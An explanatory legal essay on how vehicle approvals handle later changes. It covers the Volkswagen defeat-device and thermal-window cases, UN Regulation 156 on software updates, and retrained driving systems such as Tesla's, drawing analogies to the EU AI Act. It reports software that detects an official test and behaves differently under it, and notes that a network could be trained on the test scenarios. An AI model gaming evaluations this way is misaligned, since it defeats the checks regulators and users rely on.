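Suppose a carmaker holds an approval for a five-door petrol hatchback with an output of 90 kilowatts. It switches to a wiper motor with the same specification from another supplier. The information package names the old part, so the carmaker has to report the change. The authority sees no reason to repeat any test, so it treats the change as a revision and replaces one page of the package.

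The carmaker then reprograms the engine to deliver 105 kilowatts. Maximum power is a version feature, so the car with the new software is a new version of the existing variant. The authority asks for new measurements of emissions, noise and fuel consumption, and issues an extension when the car passes. If the carmaker later puts an electric motor and a battery into the same body, it creates a new variant. The authority will require much more testing, including of the battery, but the new variant is still covered by an extension.

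Finally, the carmaker designs a new body with a different floor and front structure but keeps the original petrol engine. The new car does not share the body structure that defines the type, so the authority refuses to amend the approval and the carmaker must apply for a new one. If the carmaker had built an estate on the old floor and front structure, it could have provided evidence of the shared structure and stayed within the type.

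Replacing the whole drivetrain leads to an extension and redesigning the body to a new approval, although most drivers would probably consider the electric car the bigger change. The classification matters more for timing than for safety, because the authority can require whatever tests a change calls for in either case. EU vehicle rules commonly apply new requirements to new types first and to existing types some years later, so a carmaker that stays within an old type has longer to meet them.

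Suppose the carmaker adjusts the engine software so that it cleans the exhaust less thoroughly in cold weather, while power, noise and the official CO2 figure stay the same. The list doesn't cover this change, so the car keeps its code, and the authority can only ask whether the change requires a test. If the standard test takes place in a warm laboratory, the car will pass it.

### When an approval lapses

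A vehicle approval has no fixed expiry date, but under Article 35 the authority must check a type of car or van seven years after the latest update of the information package, to verify that it complies with all the relevant rules. For buses, lorries and trailers the period is ten years. The authority need not repeat the type-approval tests for this check. Because each update restarts the period, a manufacturer that amends its approval every year may never reach the seven-year check, although the authority will have looked at each amendment.

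An approval becomes invalid in six situations:

- New requirements become mandatory and the authority cannot extend the approval to cover them.
- The seven- or ten-year verification shows that the type does not comply.
- The manufacturer stops production for good, which the law presumes after two years in which it has built no vehicle of the type. (The approval remains valid for registering vehicles it has already built, unless new requirements prevent this.)
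- The authority withdraws the approval.
- A restriction on an approval for new technology brings it to an end.
- The approval turns out to rest on false declarations or falsified test results, or the applicant withheld data that would have led the authority to refuse it.

If the problem concerns only one variant or version, only that part of the approval lapses, and the manufacturer can keep selling the other cars of the type. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification has no such subdivision. To get the same result, a provider that offers models fine-tuned separately for nursing and warehouse jobs would have to argue that they are separate systems.

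If a carmaker today concealed software that detects an emissions test, withheld data would be an obvious ground to consider. When Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have concealed such software, an older directive applied, and the German authority left the approvals in place.

### What Volkswagen changed, and what the authority knew

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides when combustion is hot and oxygen is plentiful. These gases pollute the air and harm health. Exhaust gas recirculation returns part of the exhaust to the cylinders, which lowers the amount of oxygen and the peak temperature. The Golf Plus relied on this technique alone to reduce nitrogen oxides, since it had no catalytic converter for them. More recirculation also produces more soot, which fills the particulate filter, and it can increase fuel consumption and make the engine run less smoothly. Engine software controls the valve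 that sets the amount of recirculation, so a manufacturer can change the balance between nitrogen oxide emissions and these drawbacks by editing a few values in a program.

The Schleswig court describes how the original software did this. It contained the speed profile of the official laboratory test. The car always started in a mode with a high rate of recirculation. As soon as the car departed from the test profile, the software switched it to a mode with a much lower rate until the next start. Emissions met the limits in the laboratory but were in some cases several times as high on the road. Volkswagen had not mentioned the software in its application for approval.

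After the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the practice in September 2015, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA) examined the European engines, known as the EA 189 family. On 15 October 2015 it found that the software was an unlawful "defeat device", the legal term for a design element that reduces the effectiveness of emission controls in normal use. The KBA attached conditions to the existing approvals rather than withdrawing them or asking for new ones. Volkswagen had to remove the device, restore compliance and obtain clearance for the new software before installing it in cars on the road. If Volkswagen failed to comply, the KBA could revoke the approvals. The Court of Justice later treated the clearance as a decision that amended a type approval, although the KBA's action was not a revision or extension under today's Article 34.

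The KBA required Volkswagen to disclose every defeat device that the company considered lawful, including the sensor values that triggered the device and its effect on emissions. The procedure also covered fuel consumption, power, torque and the durability of the emission controls. Volkswagen sorted the cars into clusters with similar technical features and tested at least one representative car from each. The KBA chose and tested further cars from the clusters. For the Golf Plus, the representative was an ordinary Golf with the same engine, and one of the cars the KBA chose was a Golf Plus. Both had the second generation of the engine, although three of the five versions of the Golf Plus at issue had the first.

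On 20 June 2016 the KBA cleared the update. The new software no longer looked for the laboratory test, but it reduced exhaust gas recirculation according to the outside temperature. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings* (2022), a press release on its judgment, gives the figures that the German court had supplied:

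- below −9 °C, the system did not recirculate any exhaust gas;
- between −9 and 11 °C, it ran at 85%;
- above 11 °C, the rate rose, reaching 100% only above 15 °C.

The average temperature in Germany in 2018 was 10.4 °C, so the car's exhaust cleaning ran below full strength on an average day. Lawyers call the temperature range in which the cleaning runs at full strength a "thermal window".

The KBA disputed that the effect began at such mild temperatures. It had driven a car through a road cycle reproduced in the laboratory and measured 284 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre at 12 °C, 264 at 10 °C and 433 at 8 °C. In its view, the jump at 8 °C proved that the reduction took effect only below 10 °C. But all three results were above the limit, at 1.58, 1.47 and 2.4 times the permitted level, which is awkward for the KBA. However, the official test for these cars used only the standard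 laboratory cycle.

The KBA recorded in an internal note that the representative car met the limits in the test and had a thermal window at low temperatures. It therefore had the relevant facts when it cleared the update, and it considered the window lawful. More testing would not have prevented the mistake that the courts later found, because that mistake was about what the law allowed.

The case also shows the limits of the list of features. A Golf Plus had the same body, doors, cylinders and axles before and after the software update. The version features include an emission level, but the entry "Euro 5" records which limits the car had to meet, not whether its exhaust is clean at 5 °C. A rule based only on listed features would have missed both the original deception and the flaw in the remedy. Retraining the hiring software is a similar change, because the provider alters numbers inside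 a program and someone who inspects only the product's parts will not notice.

### The Court of Justice's judgments of 2022

The thermal window first reached the Court of Justice from Austria, where people who had bought Volkswagen vehicles between 2011 and 2013 wanted to cancel their purchases. On 14 July 2022 the Court decided three cases together and held that software is a defeat device if it ensures compliance with the emission limits only when the temperature is between 15 and 33 °C and the altitude is below 1,000 metres. Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate', Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen's software update illegal* reported that the software meant to bring the cars into line with EU law was therefore itself prohibited. According to The Local's *Austria wins environmental case against Germany's Volkswagen at EU court* (2022), the Court also said that cars must meet the limits at temperatures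 well below 15 °C.

EU law allows a defeat device if it is needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation. Volkswagen and the KBA relied on this exception, which the Court interpreted narrowly. The device must avert an immediate risk of damage or accident serious enough to create a specific hazard during driving, and there must have been no other technical solution when the authority approved the device or the vehicle. Even a device that meets both requirements is prohibited if it operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

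The KBA's clearance itself came before the Court in case C-873/19. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental association, had lodged an objection with the KBA in November 2016 and sued in April 2018. The German government argued that the association had no right to sue, and the Schleswig court initially agreed. German law normally allows people to challenge an official decision only if it impairs their own rights. A special statute exempts recognised environmental associations from this condition, but it covers approvals of "projects", such as construction works, not approvals of products. The Schleswig court also saw a practical argument for this limit, which was that authorities approve many products and each approval would become uncertain if outsiders could contest it.

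On 8 November 2022 the Court of Justice ruled for the association. It relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice in environmental matters, and on the right to an effective remedy in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The law professor Yumiko Nakanishi explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-873/19* (2024) that member states may set criteria for which associations can sue, but may not use them to exclude whole areas of environmental law from challenge. If a national court cannot interpret its own law this way, it must set that law aside. The ruling covers decisions that amend an approval as well as those that grant one.

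Someone who objects to retrained hiring software could not use this route, because the Aarhus Convention concerns environmental law and under internal control there is no official decision to annul. A rejected applicant could complain to a market surveillance authority, which would have to decide whether to investigate the provider's own classification of the change.

### The German rulings since 2023

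The Court of Justice left it to the Schleswig court to apply these principles to the Golf Plus. On 20 February 2023 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht annulled the clearance for all five versions of the car. It also ordered the KBA to take the measures necessary to bring the cars into conformity with Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the successor to the law under which the KBA had approved them. The KBA both approves vehicles and supervises the market in Germany, so the agency responsible for finding unlawful cars on the road had declared these cars lawful.

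In January 2024, the same court ruled that the KBA also should not have approved the software fixes in 62 other diesel models of the Volkswagen, Seat and Audi brands, according to Business Recorder's *German court rules against VW's 'dieselgate' software fix* (2024). Transport Topics' *Court Rejects VW's Plan to Fix Engines With Software Update* reported that Volkswagen would appeal.

In the Golf Plus case, the KBA and Volkswagen lost their appeals in September 2025. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OVG: Abschalteinrichtung bei Diesel-Autos rechtswidrig* (2025) that the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig had found two unlawful defeat devices in the update. The court held that the KBA must promptly require Volkswagen to take all suitable remedial measures within a reasonable period. The KBA and Volkswagen maintained that the thermal window protects the engine from immediate and serious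 risks, and Volkswagen argued that it remains lawful even by 2022 standards. The court refused leave for a further appeal, but the judgment was not yet final because the KBA and Volkswagen could still challenge that refusal before the Federal Administrative Court.

More than nine years had passed since the KBA cleared the update, and owners had gone on driving the cars. When a court annuls an approval that late, the approval has already had most of its effect. The delay would matter even more for software that a provider replaces every year, because the disputed version would have been replaced long before the court ruled.

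A manufacturer cannot treat an authority's approval as a guarantee either, because it bears part of the risk that the authority has misjudged the car. In *Ein Automobilhersteller kann sich nicht deshalb von seiner Haftung* (2025), a press release on another Volkswagen case, the Court of Justice announced that type approval does not release a carmaker from liability for an unlawful defeat device. National courts may deduct the benefit the buyer had from using the car and cap the compensation at 15% of the purchase price, as long as what remains is adequate.

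Such challenges also depend on outsiders being able to read the decisions. Deutsche Umwelthilfe has asked for the KBA's recall and clearance decisions on more than 120 models from several years of diesel investigations, and Mercedes sued to prevent disclosure. The Schleswig court dismissed that suit on 27 November 2026, according to the association's own statement, *DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig*. The court had already decided in 2018 that such documents are of public interest and that the KBA must release them. A provider's internal note that a retraining was not a substantial modification would be harder to obtain, because a private company holds it.

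## UN Regulation 156: checking software updates against a vehicle's approval

The KBA had representative cars tested before it cleared Volkswagen's software update. Carmakers now routinely send updates wirelessly, and an authority could hardly have cars tested for each one. Under UN Regulation 156, the carmaker itself checks each update against the vehicle's approvals, and the authority audits how it does so. The carmaker goes to the authority about an update only if it finds that the update affects an approval.

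UN Regulations are common technical rules that countries adopt under a 1958 agreement. Most cover one subject, such as steering (Regulation 79) or automatic emergency braking (Regulation 152), and a car needs a separate approval for each. Regulation 156 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU phased it in, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). It has applied to new types since July 2022 if the manufacturer sends updates that affect approved characteristics after registration, and to new types generally since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026 it has also applied to all new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send such updates.

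### Cars that change after registration

Type approval law mainly governs production. An extension allows a manufacturer to build cars to the amended type, but it has very little legal effect on cars already on the road. Their certificates of conformity describe an older version of the type, and national registration law determines whether they may be driven.

Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, explains that software updates became a problem for vehicle approval because manufacturers wanted to add functions such as driver assistance to cars that customers already owned, and to keep updating cars throughout their lives. Zastrow worked for the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international carmakers' association. The Regulation was meant to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with its approval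 and continues to do so. After the Regulation was adopted, Zastrow still listed harmonising national laws on updating registered cars as an open point.

Registered cars also differ from one another more than new ones do. One owner may have missed two updates and another may have had a control unit replaced, so an update that works on a new car may not work on every older car of the same type.

### Auditing the company and approving the vehicle

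The original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, sets separate requirements for the manufacturer and the vehicle type. The manufacturer needs a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates. An authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. The authority may check compliance at any time and may withdraw the certificate. The manufacturer must report changes that affect the certificate's relevance.

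VCA describes this approach as very different from conventional vehicle regulations, because the manufacturer submits its management system for assessment and the agency interviews the people involved. The Dutch authority RDW explains in *Software updates* that it or a technical service it has designated carries out the audit. RDW then monitors compliance continuously, with information and cooperation from the manufacturer.

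With the certificate, the manufacturer can apply for approval of a vehicle type for software updates. The authority or a technical service tests a vehicle to check that the manufacturer has implemented its documented measures. For example, the vehicle must protect updates against tampering and must return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. Here, a vehicle's type depends on the manufacturer's designation and the design of the update process, not on the body structure.

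If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid, but the manufacturer cannot obtain new ones under the Regulation without a certificate. It therefore has a strong reason to renew.

The Regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and it counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. A model's weights are digital data, so installing a retrained model is a software update even if the program code stays the same.

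### One steering update from start to finish

Suppose a carmaker wants to change how strongly the power steering assists the driver at motorway speeds. The Regulation requires procedures for each of the following steps:

1. The carmaker identifies the cars that are to receive the update and any systems that depend on the steering software, such as stability control. It checks the last known hardware and software of those cars for compatibility.
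2. It assesses whether the update alters any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority used to approve it. It also assesses whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval. For this it must consider whether entries in the information package need changing, whether the test results still cover the modified vehicle and whether the change affects the approval.
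3. It assesses whether the update affects any other system that the car needs for safe and continued operation, and whether the car will have different functionality from when it was registered.
4. It records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, the conclusions about approved systems, whether it sought an approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. The carmaker must keep this record for every update, including those it considers irrelevant to approval.
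5. The new steering behaviour affects compliance with Regulation 79, so the carmaker applies to the authority, which decides what further evidence it needs. In Zastrow's example, the steering approval moves from extension 00 to extension 01.
6. The carmaker changes the identifier for the steering software, which in the example goes from R79SWIN 0023 to R79SWIN 0024. It informs the authorities that cars already registered may receive the new version.
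7. It delivers the update. The owner must be able to learn beforehand what will change and how long installation will take, and the car must have enough power to finish or to recover from a failure. If installation while driving might be unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car in the meantime.

In step 2, the carmaker has to ask whether the old test results still cover the modified vehicle. On the broader reading of the AI Act, the provider of the hiring software has to ask the same question, but has to infer this requirement from the word "affected".

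The Regulation also specifies the baselines for comparison, which the AI Act leaves open. The carmaker compares the updated car's functions with those at approval and its functionality with that at registration. A carmaker that increases steering assistance slightly in each of ten updates therefore can't justify the tenth merely by comparing it with the ninth.

### What an RXSWIN identifies

RXSWIN stands for "RX Software Identification Number", where X is the number of a UN Regulation. For example, the manufacturer defines an R79SWIN for the software that matters to the steering approval and an R152SWIN for automatic emergency braking. These identifiers were optional in the original version of Regulation 156.

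The manufacturer keeps a register with an entry for each RXSWIN. The entry lists the relevant software versions and data for checking their integrity, such as hash values. A hash value is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.

The RXSWIN changes far less often, because the manufacturer has to change it only when a software modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Suppose R79SWIN 0023 covers the software in three control units, and the manufacturer corrects a spelling mistake in an error message in one of them. The software version and hash value change, and the manufacturer updates the register, but the identifier remains 0023. Two cars with the same R79SWIN can therefore contain different code.

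An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and check whether the manufacturer may use that software on that car. The number does not show how the steering behaves, what the last update changed or how the software performed in tests. An unchanged number also does not prove that an update was harmless, because the manufacturer judges whether an update requires a new one. To check that judgement, the authority needs the register and the records of individual updates, which it can request.

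Hash values and RXSWINs together offer a practical way to define a type of software. Under the Regulation, the hash identifies the file and the RXSWIN identifies what the authority has approved. The provider of the hiring software could similarly record a hash for each set of weights and give each conformity assessment its own number, but it would still have to decide which weights each assessment covers.

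### A map update and a braking update

Suppose the carmaker prepares an update with a new road map and a music app. The map appears only on the navigation screen, and neither the map nor the app affects an approved system. The carmaker records this conclusion, tests the update and delivers it. No RXSWIN changes. The authority does not approve the update and may never look at it unless it selects the record during an audit.

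The result may be different in another car that receives the same map. If a driver assistance system uses the map to determine the speed limit, the carmaker must identify that dependency and assess how the update affects the approved system. The description "map update" is therefore a poor basis for classification, because the effect depends on which other systems in the car use the data.

Suppose the carmaker makes the automatic emergency brake react 0.2 seconds later because drivers have complained about false alarms. The update adds no function and changes no part, but at 50 kilometres per hour the car travels nearly three metres further before braking begins. The original tests were done on a car that reacted sooner, so the carmaker should seek an extension of its braking approval, have the relevant tests repeated and change the R152SWIN. The later reaction may well be an improvement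 overall if the false alarms were dangerous, but the old measurements are still not valid for the new software.

Many updates fall between these examples. A new filter for camera images might be meant only to improve the parking display but also change the images that the braking system receives. If the engineers overlook this connection, they will classify the update as irrelevant to the vehicle's approval and probably won't test the brakes.

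### The 01 series and the debates of 2025 and 2026

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted 42 to 0 in November 2025 to approve the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156. These amendments make RXSWINs mandatory for updates after registration.

This raised the question of which approvals need an identifier. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a proposal from a paper for the June 2026 meeting of the UN task force on cyber security and software updates. Every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update process would need an identifier, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for the system concerned. A car with updatable steering, brakes and lane-keeping would have several identifiers, even if an update affected only the brakes.

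Many of the technical Regulations did not yet contain provisions for recording an RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* reports that in September 2026, more than five years after Regulation 156 entered into force, Japan still had basic questions about it. Japan asked whether manufacturers can carry out approval-relevant updates at all under Regulations without these provisions, and whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval are expected to have access to the manufacturer's register.

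GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a proposal to add the missing provisions to about a dozen Regulations, including those on braking and steering. It would also allow separate approvals for the software of new cars and of cars already registered. Suppose a carmaker switches to a different type of camera in 2027, when new cars must also meet a stricter version of the braking Regulation. The cars it sold in 2025 still need software updates, but they lack the new camera and may be unable to meet the stricter rules. The carmaker could get a new approval for the older cars' software without having to repeat tests unnecessarily.

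The proposal also covers vehicle models that are no longer in production. An approval normally ends when production stops for good, so a carmaker that wanted to update ten-year-old cars would have no approval to extend. Under the proposal, production would not count as definitively discontinued if the manufacturer intends to obtain further extensions for software updates. The Netherlands expressed concerns about this treatment of discontinued vehicles and about having several type approvals. In September 2026, the working party that prepares these rules deferred the revised text to its next session.

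Japan has also proposed changing what manufacturers declare. In the original version, a manufacturer that does not store RXSWINs on the car must declare the relevant software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever they change. In September 2026, Japan proposed replacing this duty with a declaration of the link between versions and RXSWINs, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan's November proposal keeps the original duty and adds the link. The November version seems better, because the authority would learn of new versions even when the manufacturer has not asked for an extension.

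The task force's draft mandate, which runs until November 2029, includes possible work on sorting updates into categories or on a new numbering system for approvals. Agreed categories would leave less of the initial judgement to manufacturers. The map example suggests that these categories would need to be based on an update's effects rather than its name.

### How much the authority can learn from an audit

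The system's main advantage is that the authority's workload does not grow in proportion to the number of updates. The manufacturer must also document even the updates it considers harmless, so there is a record to examine if something goes wrong. By contrast, no outside body audits the hiring software provider's procedures for managing modifications before the provider relies on them.

The disadvantage is that the manufacturer, which has an interest in avoiding new tests and delays, decides whether the authority examines an update. Honest mistakes may be harder to find, because the manufacturer will have documented a complete procedure that reached the wrong conclusion.

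The Regulation partly addresses this in its rules on conformity of production. Authorities must periodically check the manufacturer's decisions, particularly where it chose not to notify them of an update, and may do so by sampling. The protection this gives depends on the sample size. Suppose a carmaker classified 200 updates as irrelevant in three years and was wrong about five of them. If the authority examines 20 at random, it has about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five, and it would still have to recognise the mistake. The authority would do better to concentrate on software connected to brakes, steering and other safety systems.

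Sampling does not help if the authority shares the manufacturer's mistake, as the KBA did over Volkswagen's thermal window.

The auditor also needs to know the vehicles. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Associations of carmakers and suppliers opposed requiring the same authority to do both, because manufacturers would need several approvals of the same management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) reports that the working party nevertheless adopted the requirement in September 2026 and that the World Forum is due to vote on it in March 2027. The associations' concern about cost is reasonable, but an authority that has only seen another authority's certificate will find it hard to judge how a manufacturer classifies its updates.

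There is little evidence on how well manufacturers classify updates in practice. Authorities and industry tried out the draft rules in 2019, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists reports from RDW, the KBA, Japan and industry associations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity/Software Updates task force update* (2019) records that in September the task force's British co-chair called the test phase positive and reported that the draft on cyber security, which was separate from the one on software updates, had "worked and provided value". A trial held before the Regulation existed could show whether auditors were able to apply the procedures, but not how often manufacturers would later misclassify updates under commercial pressure.

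There seem to be no public figures on how many updates manufacturers classify as irrelevant, how often authorities disagree or how many certificates they have withdrawn. The most useful study would repeat the approval tests on cars before and after installing a sample of updates that manufacturers considered irrelevant. Authorities already want more information about some systems than the usual reports provide. After approving Tesla's driver assistance system FSD Supervised, the Dutch authority RDW temporarily increased mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

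## Automated driving systems that are retrained after approval

Many systems that steer cars on motorways and in cities rely on neural networks, which turn camera images into an estimate of the car's surroundings or directly into steering and braking commands. Manufacturers improve these systems largely by retraining the networks on new recordings of traffic. A carmaker that installs the new weights in cars already on the road has the same problem as the provider of the hiring software, except that a public authority approved the old version.

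### The rules for assisted and automated driving

Which rules apply depends on how much of the driving the system takes over:

- UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems. These steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises and remains responsible.
- UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The driver may look away but must take over when the system asks.
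- The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles.
- Draft UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems more generally and is meant to apply in many countries.

The World Forum voted for the draft on 24 June 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that it would take effect in January 2027. A formal step remained after the vote, although news reports called the rules adopted. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless countries object within six months (United Nations notice, 2026). That period was still running in early December, so no authority could yet approve a car under the rules.

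### What the authority compares a changed version with

Under all these rules, the manufacturer declares the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds and weather. This resembles the intended purpose in the AI Act but is usually more precise. If a lane-keeping system is approved for speeds up to 60 km/h, the carmaker cannot raise the limit to 90 km/h in an update without going back to the authority, even if the update doesn't change the model's weights.

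Retraining normally leaves the declared conditions unchanged, so the question is whether the retrained system still belongs to the approved type. Regulation 157 treats cars as one type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the characteristics and design of the system. It is unclear from this definition whether new weights are a new design or a new setting of the old one. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification to the type, and the authority chooses between a revision, an extension and a new approval, much as under EU law. Whether a retrained version reaches the authority depends mainly on the manufacturer's own assessment under Regulation 156.

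The test results are easier to interpret if it is clear which software produced them. The proposal to add software provisions to about a dozen Regulations, including 157 and 171, would help. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers would have to give the testing body information on the hardware and software that influence performance, together with the test reports.

Regulation 157 also holds a retrained system to the same benchmark as its predecessor. When another car cuts in ahead, the system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. The regulation assumes that this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time.

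Track tests cover few situations, however, and a network can pass them all and still fail elsewhere. A manufacturer could even train it on the test scenarios. The authority therefore also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and monitoring cars in use. For driverless systems, the manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The new UN rules rely more on these audits, safety cases and in-service reports than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the World Forum's records in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Shoosmiths explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is sufficient.

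A safety case could be a useful format for retraining because it links each claim to its evidence. Suppose a carmaker claims that its system detects pedestrians at night and supports this with 50,000 simulated encounters, 40 track tests and a year of road data. After retraining, all three kinds of evidence concern the old weights. The carmaker can repeat the simulations overnight and the track tests in about a week, but it cannot quickly replace the year of road data. It would have to argue that the old road data are still informative, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept that argument. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), which is meant to advise on such evidence, was still a draft awaiting restructuring when the World Forum voted.

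### Tesla's application and RDW's tests

Tesla's FSD (Full Self-Driving) Supervised is a driver assistance system for city streets and motorways. RDW, the Dutch authority, says drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. Sensors monitor their eyes and hands, and persistently inattentive drivers temporarily lose access to the system.

On 20 March 2026 Tesla announced that it had finished the final phase of vehicle testing with RDW. According to MarkLines' *Tesla completes final vehicle testing phase for full self-driving (Supervised)*, Tesla had submitted the documents for an approval under Regulation 171 with exemptions under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858. Article 39 allows an authority to approve new technology that existing rules do not accommodate, if the manufacturer demonstrates at least an equivalent level of safety.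 An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it.

Tesla needed the exemptions because its system does not fully comply with Regulation 171, as Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, argued in a letter to RDW that the functions appear to exceed even what a forthcoming amendment to the Regulation would allow (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). Ford also has an approval under Article 39, for hands-off driving on motorways.

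RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) counts over 400 individual compliance requirements. By RDW's own account, the evidence came from two sources:

- RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. Testing on tracks and public roads took over 3,000 hours and included busy city traffic and extreme weather.
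- Tesla supplied data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. RDW compared data from these cars with data from the latest Teslas without the system. It also checked how Tesla had collected the data and had its own experts review the statistical analysis.

The comparison with other Teslas makes sense for an exemption, because those cars comply with the ordinary rules. But it does not directly show whether one version of FSD Supervised is better than another.

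When RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, it described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring. In June, RDW said only that the system was at least as safe as the others. If the original was safer, a retrained version could be noticeably worse and still meet the June description.

### Recognition by other countries

Other EU countries can choose whether to recognise the Dutch approval. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had done so by mid-June, according to Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*. Finland followed on 10 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*), and then Italy. Jakobi put the total at twelve on 2 December.

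Approval for the whole EU requires a vote in a committee of the 27 member states. At least 15 of them, representing 65% of the population, must agree. The committee did not vote at two earlier meetings, and its next opportunity is 15 December 2026, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

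The negotiations have also changed the product. In October, the German transport ministry announced its support for EU-wide approval after agreeing with Tesla that the system may exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, as Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Tesla also offered to drop the name "Full Self-Driving". Everyone involved still considers further technical changes necessary, according to a Commission letter cited by Jakobi. The version that the committee eventually approves will therefore differ from the one that RDW tested for 18 months, and somebody will have to judge how much of the original evidence still applies.

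### The changes of November 2026

RDW made such a judgement in November, when it approved several changes Tesla had requested. Drivers could previously let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that the new maximum is 10%. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, other speed-related functions are off by default, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla delivers the changes wirelessly.

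According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW found that the changes would not adversely affect how the system works or how the car drives, and would not have unexpected effects. The existing approval still applied under the same conditions, so RDW did not change the approval documents. It informed the nine other EU countries that were then relying on its approval.

RDW thus assessed the update without issuing an extension. It asked whether the change made anything worse. This resembles old wording in UN Regulations that allows an authority to accept modifications unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect. The AI Act is stricter, at least on paper, because compliance can be "affected" by an improvement. If the provider of the hiring software only reduced the maximum weight that recruiters can give to one criterion, the assessment would probably stand under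 a test like RDW's.

The November changes are an easy case because they restricted a setting and replaced a name. A car allowed to drive at 110 km/h in a 100 zone is fairly obviously no more dangerous than one allowed to drive at 150. One cannot predict the effect of new weights this way. There seems to be no public account of how RDW would treat an update that retrains the network, including which tests it would repeat.

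### The American alternative

Under American self-certification, Tesla can send customers a retrained version of its driving software without asking the regulator, NHTSA. If the software turns out to be defective, a recall often fixes it with another update.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States (NHTSA recall 23V-838). NHTSA had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot, an older Tesla assistance system, since August 2021 and was concerned that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's remedy was a wireless update that added warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, citing 20 crashes involving cars that already had the new software.

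The recall came 28 months after the investigation began, longer than RDW's entire assessment of FSD Supervised, and customers kept using the system in the meantime. Once Tesla had written the remedy, the company could send it to two million cars without waiting for an authority to test it. That speed was of limited use because nobody had established beforehand that the remedy would keep drivers attentive. The effectiveness of Tesla's driver monitoring was still in question in September 2026, when a congressman asked NHTSA whether it works, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

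American driving data is also hard to use as evidence in Europe. When the Netherlands approved FSD Supervised, Tesla cited "billions of kilometers", which heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* took to be worldwide data. But RDW emphasises that the American and European versions are not comparable. The versions before and after retraining may not be comparable either.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

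None of the rules described here requires a carmaker to prove statistically that a retrained system is at least as safe as the approved one. The authority checks that the retrained system meets the requirements and can ask for further tests if the old results no longer cover it. How convincing the tests are depends on how many there are and what they measure.

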